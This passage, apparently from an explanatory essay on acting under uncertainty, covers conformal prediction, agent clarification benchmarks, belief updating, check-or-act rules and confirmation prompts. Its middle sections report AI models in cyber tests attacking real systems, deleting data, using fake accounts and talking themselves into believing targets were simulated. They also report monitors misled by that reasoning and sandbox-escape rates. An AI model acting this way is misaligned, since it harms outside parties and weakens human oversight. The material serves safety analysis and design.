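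The cutoff in step 3 comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Somebody first collects N calibration cases and labels the right option in each. The score of a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. For a target error rate ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

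k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.72. The program then keeps any option with a score of 0.72 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.28. In a new scene, a person asks for "something to drink from" and the model assigns probabilities to three objects.

| Option | Probability | Score | Keep it? |
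|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the blue mug | 0.45 | 0.55 | yes |
| Bring the white mug | 0.38 | 0.62 | yes |
| Bring the glass | 0.17 | 0.83 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "The blue mug or the white one?"

The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, provided the case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the lowest 90 places, in which case the right option survives the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A bad model gives high scores to the calibration cases, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the program still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

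If each step were 90% reliable, a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one calibration case, scored by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. It then uses the resulting threshold at every step.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% applies to all cases together, including those in which the robot asks and a person picks the right option, so the robot may be right less often than that when it acts alone. If it asks in 60 cases out of 100, all ten permitted errors could fall among the 40 in which it acts alone, an error rate of 25%. The guarantee also counts every error equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as choosing the wrong mug.

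The 90% rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate will typically be a few percentage points above or below 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold so that they could be 99% confident of reaching the target with the set they had.

For a task to succeed, the text description must also include the relevant objects, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, none of which the calculation covers. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without any help, the robot completed 51%. In a separate test with toy food, KnowNo reached its 75% target almost exactly but asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

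The guarantee fails in a new setting because the ranking argument no longer holds. Suppose the 99 cases came from a home with two or three mugs, and the robot moves to a café with thirty. The model spreads its probability over many more objects, and the right one may score above 0.72 in 30% of cases instead of 10%. The program will then discard the right option three times as often as the guarantee allows, and nothing in its output will show this. The owner has to collect new cases from the café. Ren and colleagues took 1.5 to 4 hours to label each calibration set.

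### How often current agents ask

Most agents in recent tests guessed when they could have asked. Chen and colleagues included 28 tasks in which the video showed several objects that the wearer might have meant. The agents could ask a question at any time, and the answer would have shown which one was meant. Six models asked in only 3 of 168 attempts. Four of the models selected the right item in 78 of their 112 attempts, but in 69 of those 78, at least two objects still fitted the request when the agent chose. A score based only on the result counts these guesses as successes. The models asked more often on a separate set that combined ambiguity with later changes, where Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer for 26 of 68 ambiguities and a DeepSeek model for 9.

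Guessing which object a person means is more dangerous when the agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 system-administration tasks, some modeled on real accidents such as GitLab's database deletion, with each instruction written in 32 versions. Some versions named the exact target, while others used a phrase like "the old one", which matched several objects. In the runs where the agents acted, they changed an unintended object or did more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets were the main cause of wrong-target actions. Agents were barely less willing to act when the instruction indicated a shared or live system. The researchers chose tasks with dangerous alternatives and turned off confirmation prompts, so these figures don't estimate how often agents err in everyday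 work.

Agents also ask the wrong questions. In the phone tasks of *iPrefBench* (2026), some missing details were in the user's history and others were known only to the user. The best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details known only to the user, and 23% to 40% of the questions agents asked were unnecessary.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 44 users, who put the same 74 tasks in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion on these requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted incorrectly on something the user did say, which a question at the start might not prevent. Real users might also answer differently from simulated ones.

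It also matters which part of the instructions is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with the goal, context or constraints made vague or removed. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points, and many agents stopped or asked. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. To estimate the effect of answering the agents' questions, the researchers replaced the results of each run that contained a question with the same agent's results under full instructions. This recovered unfinished work, but most of the constraint violations remained. An agent can easily notice that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has less reason to ask about a restriction that nobody mentioned.

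There is some evidence that AI systems can get better at asking for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to clarify asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) tested a program meant for robots that asks about requests such as "tidy the desk up" and then shows a picture of the proposed result. People rated how well the result matched their intention at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for a model that asked nothing. Only six people took part, the program edited photographs instead of moving objects, and the comparison model dates from early 2025.

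The software around an agent can catch some ambiguities without relying on the model to notice them. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend that it support targeted questions before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement. In the manager's case, a program could search for every table that fits "old customer table" before allowing a deletion, and make the agent ask her which one she means if it finds more than one. This would stop the agent from guessing between the two tables, but if only one table matched and she meant one with a different name, the agent could still delete the wrong table.

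## How to judge unseen state from evidence before acting

The engineer now knows which customer table the manager wants her to delete, but she doesn't know whether her page is connected to the test system or the live one. She can look for indirect evidence, such as a newest order that is only a minute old, which would make the live system more likely. Before she clicks, she has to decide how much this evidence should change her mind and whether to look for more.

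### Putting numbers on a guess

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes her situation with six parts:

- the possible states s, here "live" and "test"
- the possible actions a, which include looking as well as deleting
- the possible observations o
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′
- Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′
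- R(s, a), the gain or loss from taking action a in state s

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier. The actor doesn't see the state, so it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possibility. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N.

N is the sum of the numerators for all the states. The sum over s accounts for changes in the system, and Z accounts for what the actor saw. If the actor only looks and nothing changes, the formula reduces to the version of Bayes' rule that the robot used to choose between two mugs.

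Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the page is live. She then finds an order that is one minute old. She would expect this 80% of the time on the live system and 4% of the time on the test system, where a script occasionally creates fake orders. Finding such an order is therefore 20 times as likely if the page is live.

| State | Belief before | Probability of a fresh order | Product | Belief after |
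|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.078 = 0.51 |
| Test | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.038 / 0.078 = 0.49 |

Because "test" was 19 times more likely to begin with, evidence of 20 to 1 against it only makes her about 51% confident that it is wrong. Another independent clue of the same strength would bring her to about 95%. Looking at the newest order again a minute later would not be independent evidence, because the script that made the first fake order could easily have made the second.

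Beliefs also go out of date. If there is a 2% chance that a colleague switches the page from test to live while she is at lunch, her original 5% estimate that the page is live rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%, although she has observed nothing new.

### Clues that differ between the states

A check is useful only if its result tends to differ between the two states. Both databases have a "customers" table, so finding one leaves the engineer's belief at 5%, however many times she checks. Querying the name of the connected server is much better, provided the answer comes from the server itself and not from a label that somebody copied along with the page.

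Like the answer to a clarifying question, the result must also be able to change what she does, so looking up the server's name is pointless if she will click anyway.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and G the gain if it is right. Acting immediately is worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL.

A perfect check stops every wrong action and costs c, so checking first is worth

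(1 − p)G − c.

A perfect check is worth doing when the expected loss from a mistake, pL, exceeds the cost of checking, c.

Real checks make errors of their own. If a check catches a fraction d of the wrong actions and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the good ones, checking first is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − d)L − c.

Subtracting the value of acting immediately gives the rule

check when pdL > c + (1 − p)fG.

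The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the burden of running it plus the value of the good work it blocks. With p = 0.02, d = 0.9, f = 0.05, G = 10 and c = 1, whether to check depends on the size of the loss.

| | L = 20 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, pdL | 0.36 | 180 |
| Cost of the check, c + (1 − p)fG | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Average result without the check | 9.40 | −190.20 |
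| Average result with the check | 8.27 | −11.69 |

The check breaks even when the loss L is about 83. At L = 20, it would do slight harm even if it took no time or effort to run, because it blocks good work worth 0.49 and prevents only 0.36 in losses.

At L = 10,000, checking is clearly better than acting blindly, but the engineer would still lose 11.69 on average. She would do better to leave the table alone and lose nothing. The rule only compares checking with acting, so she has to consider doing nothing separately. Adding a second check with the same accuracy and cost would raise the average result to about +4.9 if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If both checks read the same settings file, the second adds almost nothing.

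People rarely know p, the probability that acting without checking will cause a loss, precisely, but this matters less when the possible loss is large. If the loss would be $10,000 and a perfect check costs $1, checking is worthwhile whenever p is above one in 10,000. An engineer who is "99% sure" the action is safe still has good reason to check, because a 1% chance of loss is 100 times that threshold.

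### Four incidents in which the targets were real

The rule can go wrong if the actor supplies its own value for p, since an actor that wants to finish the job has a reason to keep it low. This may have happened in a series of accidents at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026, and followed it on September 9 with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and a much deeper analysis.

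In each case, Anthropic was testing a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional organization's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

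| Model | How it described its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, and got into one company's live database |
| Internal research model | simulated, and later real | got into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognizing the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records |
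| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | part of the exercise | got into an outsider's system after trying to abandon the task |

The early Opus 4.6 had broken its own exercise and tried eight times to abort, but the abort command didn't work. Anthropic has studied that case less closely than the other three and considers it no more severe.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. In a session of nearly 1,900 actions, the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before each action, that it was in a simulation.

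To test whether the model could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the session, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly labeled new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and had not addressed whether it was real in 27%.

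Bayes' rule would predict part of this gap, because the copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access and so started with a different belief. An actor that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should interpret one realistic web page as a realistic simulation. But ten independent clues, each only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise the probability that the internet is real from 1% to 91%. The clues in this session were not fully independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would explain many of them at once. Still, the model never systematically tested that explanation.

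The change over time is harder to excuse, because the model became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems even as evidence that the internet was real accumulated. Anthropic paused the session at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the software.

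Anthropic next edited the record and let the model continue from there. In one experiment, the model continued from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When the record contained stronger evidence that the target was a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without that evidence.

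Only an unambiguous notice stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used that route, and in 22% of these continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead. Under the check-or-act rule, the model should be cautious long before the evidence is this clear, because even a small probability of harming a stranger's system outweighs the value of solving an exercise.

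In one exchange, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5% but was proceeding anyway. When the questioner asked why, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. The lower figure doesn't justify proceeding either. Anthropic asked the same kind of question whenever the model admitted some possibility of harm. The model switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

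Reminding the model of the exercise's limits worked well, but the effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took before the critical point.

| Turns between the reminder and the critical point | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

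Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues an activity largely because it has already been doing it. This would also help explain why its reading of the evidence got worse during the session. Since an agent can evidently lose track of an instruction within three turns, designers should put the relevant fact immediately before the risky action.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where the model referred to a simulation, the translation indicated that the environment was real. The translations are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

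### Not knowing, and knowing but proceeding

An actor that goes ahead because it doesn't know the state should stop when it learns it, but one that proceeds despite knowing needs a different remedy. Anthropic's edited sessions help distinguish these cases by showing which piece of information changes what a model does.

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also described itself as authorized to be there. In reruns, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed this rate, to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The hidden state that mattered was whether the model had permission, so more evidence that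 the company existed made little difference.

The model could have caught this mistake without new evidence. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 acknowledged every time that it did not. But ownership or permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the reruns.

The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. In its reasoning, the model labeled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy that saw each item alone labeled 66% as real. Later the model recognized a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the session from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic inserted into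 its reasoning a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time.

Anthropic changed the instructions so that this model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In reruns that began when it discovered that its original target had disappeared, the model always quit within four turns. A working way to quit might also have helped the early Opus 4.6, which had tried to do so.

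The clearest evidence that models can proceed knowingly comes from a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

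In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that case with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then asked some copies of the model for a judgment and let others continue the task. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, the copies that continued the task still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

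Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

"Knowing" may also be too strong a word for some of these runs. A direct question makes a model consider something it might never have raised by itself. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. In the others, the model may have had the necessary facts but not used them. If so, the software around an agent could help by making it answer the question before each risky action, although Mythos 5's retreats under questioning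 suggest that this would not always be enough.

Some of the reasoning used clues that could not distinguish the two states. The developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the developer was an AI character in the exercise. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

An actor's false belief can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation made them look permissible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good general policy, though. The monitor caught the internal research model's case only because that model had written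 about the harm it noticed.

A check that runs before each action is more likely to prevent harm. Anthropic's coding tool has one, and Anthropic estimates that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. The value of d in the check-or-act rule can evidently vary widely between cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August post from Anthropic, describes a newer classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access.

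### Two readings of the same events

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, or how reliably they act as intended. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) It argued that the models had been following instructions and had "arguably reasonably" taken what they found for a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

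By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. The internal model's decision to stop, which had seemed reassuring, also turned out to be a rare result.

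The July reading is still correct about how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But a faulty connection can't explain why Mythos 5 didn't change its actions when the evidence got stronger. Similar behavior also occurred without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberate in the AISI test and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. That test was also flawed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some challenges prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Impossible tasks seem to bring out the behavior, but they don't excuse attacking a stranger.

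Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to the transcripts and to its employees, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR too. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. On October 20, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review concerns a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

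### Whether newer models judge better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran newer models through them. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Another gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or escaping their sandbox, the closed environment they run in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
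|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its public models in every scenario, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

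The rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. A more serious problem is that the scenarios were simulated. In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it also said that the situation was in some way fake, and it was right. A careful agent might reasonably say the same after noticing clumsy, machine-written messages. The tests therefore show what models do when they believe nothing is real, but not how well they would recognize a real system.

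The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, which did not attack in their experiments, more often wrote that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They also found that models with this suspicion generally hold back. XenoSpectrum describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about the explanation. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out awareness of being tested.

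Anthropic has some evidence for the effect of training. It left out some tasks from Mythos 5's final training that rewarded the model only for accepting that it was blocked. There were signs that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it finished training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

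Training could also affect a model's initial belief. Models learn largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic thinks this may lead them to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Although that is a good first guess in training, it is a bad one when somebody has connected the model to live systems.

A newer model is not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their own comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

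### A false tip to the police

An agent can also affect strangers without hacking. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes how Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The submission was recorded as spam and never reached investigators, who learned about it only when Anthropic contacted them in October.

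It's unclear from the published account whether the model thought the form was a practice page or knew it was live and submitted it anyway. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors it disclosed that week to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In another of these cases, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Better evidence about the site would do little to help a model that ignores a clear stopping point.

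The state of the police form was easy to judge in advance. A page chosen at random from the public web is almost certainly live, so p was close to 1 for any invented submission, and no further check could have made one worth sending. Anthropic could have let the model practice filling in forms while the surrounding software blocked the final "Submit", which would have protected the police whatever the model believed.

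## How to ask for confirmation that reveals a wrong target

When the engineer clicks "Delete" to remove the test customers, a box opens with the words "Are you sure?" She answers yes because she had already decided to delete them. If the page is connected to the live system, she sees the same box and gives the same answer. The box can help her notice a slip of the hand, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Edit". It rarely helps her notice a wrong target, because she is thinking about the action she intended and the box doesn't show the one she is about to take.

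### Rewriting the box

A typical version reads:

> Are you sure you want to delete this table?
>
> [Yes] [No]

A better one would be:

> Delete the table "customers" from the LIVE system (server db-live)?
>
> This removes 48,210 customers. The newest was added one minute ago.
>
> You cannot undo this. It also deletes all backups of the table.
>
> [Delete 48,210 live customers] [Cancel]

The new box shows the object, the environment, the scale and whether she can reverse the deletion. Any of these details could contradict what she believes. If she skims past "LIVE", she may still stop when she sees 48,210 rows, because her test table has only 200. The button label repeats the action for people who read only buttons.

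*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. At PocketOS, such a prompt would have had to mention the backups, which disappeared from view along with the volume.

The facts in the confirmation box, like the fields of a full command, have to come from a source unaffected by the engineer's mistake. Here, that source is the server that will carry out the deletion.

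Prompts from AI agents often show the command instead of its effect on the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid the frequent prompts.

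### What each form of confirmation can reveal

| Form | What it can reveal | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the target | a wrong object or environment | a few seconds of reading | people stop reading |
| Typing the target's name | a mismatch between the name in mind and the real one | several seconds of typing | people copy the name from the prompt |
| Previewing the changes (a dry run) | unexpected scale or side effects | minutes, if the list is long | a small error is easy to miss |
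| Spoken readback | a misheard instruction | a few seconds for two people | the instruction may have been wrong |
| Approval by a second person | one person's oversight | a delay and a colleague's time | both may rely on the same false information |

How well typing a name works depends on what the prompt already shows. If the box displays "customers" and tells the engineer to type it, she copies the word, which is correct in both the test and live systems. The box could instead ask which environment she means to change, without showing the current one. If she types "test" on the live page, the service can refuse the change, as it could with a full command, even if she hasn't noticed the mistake.

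A preview reveals a wrong target only if it looks different from a preview of the right one. Before `terraform destroy` removed Grigorev's course platform, a preview would have listed a network, servers and a database, much as he might have expected for the duplicates. The creation date of each resource, or the amount of data in it, would have been more useful. A preview should also put deletions and surprises at the top, because people may overlook them in a long list. In user studies of a computer-use agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps.

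### Readback on the radio

Pilots confirm most instructions from air traffic control by repeating them. For example, when a controller tells a pilot to contact the next control center on 125.46, the pilot repeats the frequency and the aircraft's call sign. The controller can then compare what the pilot understood with what she meant, which she couldn't do if the pilot had only said "yes".

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined ten hours of recordings from the Kansas City control center. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly (0.77%). Eight of the errors concerned a radio frequency and one concerned an altitude. The controllers corrected seven and missed two (22%). A similar study from 1993 found an almost identical error rate of 0.76%, with controllers missing 11% of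 the errors. The newer study had too few errors for the difference between 11% and 22% to mean much.

Other studies found that controllers missed more. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on airport towers in which pilots made errors in at most 1% of readbacks and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of approach control found errors in 6% of readbacks and reported that 92% of them went uncorrected, although differences in method may explain the gap. So the share of errors that controllers catch is quite uncertain. Controllers also have to listen for something rare. In the Kansas City recordings, there were about 130 instructions for every wrong readback.

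A computer could also check readbacks. *SCOPE* (2026) uses language models for this. In one example, a controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". A simpler program accepted the readback, but the language model detected the error.

Readback can't reveal that the controller chose the wrong instruction, because a pilot who reads it back accurately repeats the error. Lennertz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of lost radio contact in the same airspace, in which controllers issued the wrong frequency in 14% of cases.

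An AI agent can use readback too, but it has to report the target it found. If it tells the manager "I'll delete the old customer table", she hears her own phrase and agrees. If it says "I'll delete customers_backup, which changed yesterday", she has a chance to object.

### What repetition does to a warning

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how habituation affected behavior over three weeks. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it each weekday on their own phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they passed a quiz on these four before starting.

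The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. At first they rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the rate fell to 55% by the end. For the others, the store kept changing the warning's appearance, with new designs every few days, and the rate fell only to 76%.

The students still cared about the permissions, and afterwards rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7. But they had installed risky apps without anything bad happening, so some may have decided that the warnings didn't matter. Users learn the same thing from ordinary confirmation prompts, since most of them precede a harmless action.

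People may not notice when a familiar prompt changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An engineer who has repeatedly dismissed boxes that say "TEST" may well dismiss one that says "LIVE" without noticing the difference.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

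Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's first account of "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews commands in place of the user (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure proves that people approve carelessly. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and that doesn't show that they would recognize a dangerous command.

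In a controlled test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

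The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose customers' data is at stake. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted people to use. Even so, a prompt that fails to stop most of the clearly dangerous commands is unlikely to do much better with commands aimed at the wrong target, which often look normal.

Auto mode can also miss wrong targets, because its reviewing model may lack the information needed to check them. In an early test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so if an agent canceled "job abc123", the model couldn't check whether the agent had looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the model some of the missing state, such as whether a folder contains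 unsaved changes before a command discards them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so people who are careful about code are not necessarily careful about approving actions. People who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents did so more often than people who didn't, 70% against 43%. These figures are self-reported, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used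 agents.

Showing people fewer confirmation prompts doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

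| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Approved when prompted about an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model let some actions through | 10 | 46% |
| The person wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People in the last group could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because Yan assigned some of them to the group without randomizing, and a person who chose "never" saw no prompt to refuse. But even with the automatic blocks included, this group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The prompts described each action plainly, so many people evidently approved because the action seemed useful.

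Refusing one command may not prevent the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. If the engineer refuses a deletion because it targets the live system, the refusal should cover every way of carrying out that deletion.

### Three signatures and one false screen

A second approver is useful if she can see something the first one missed. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people approved the same transaction on February 21, 2025, and the company lost about $1.5 billion.

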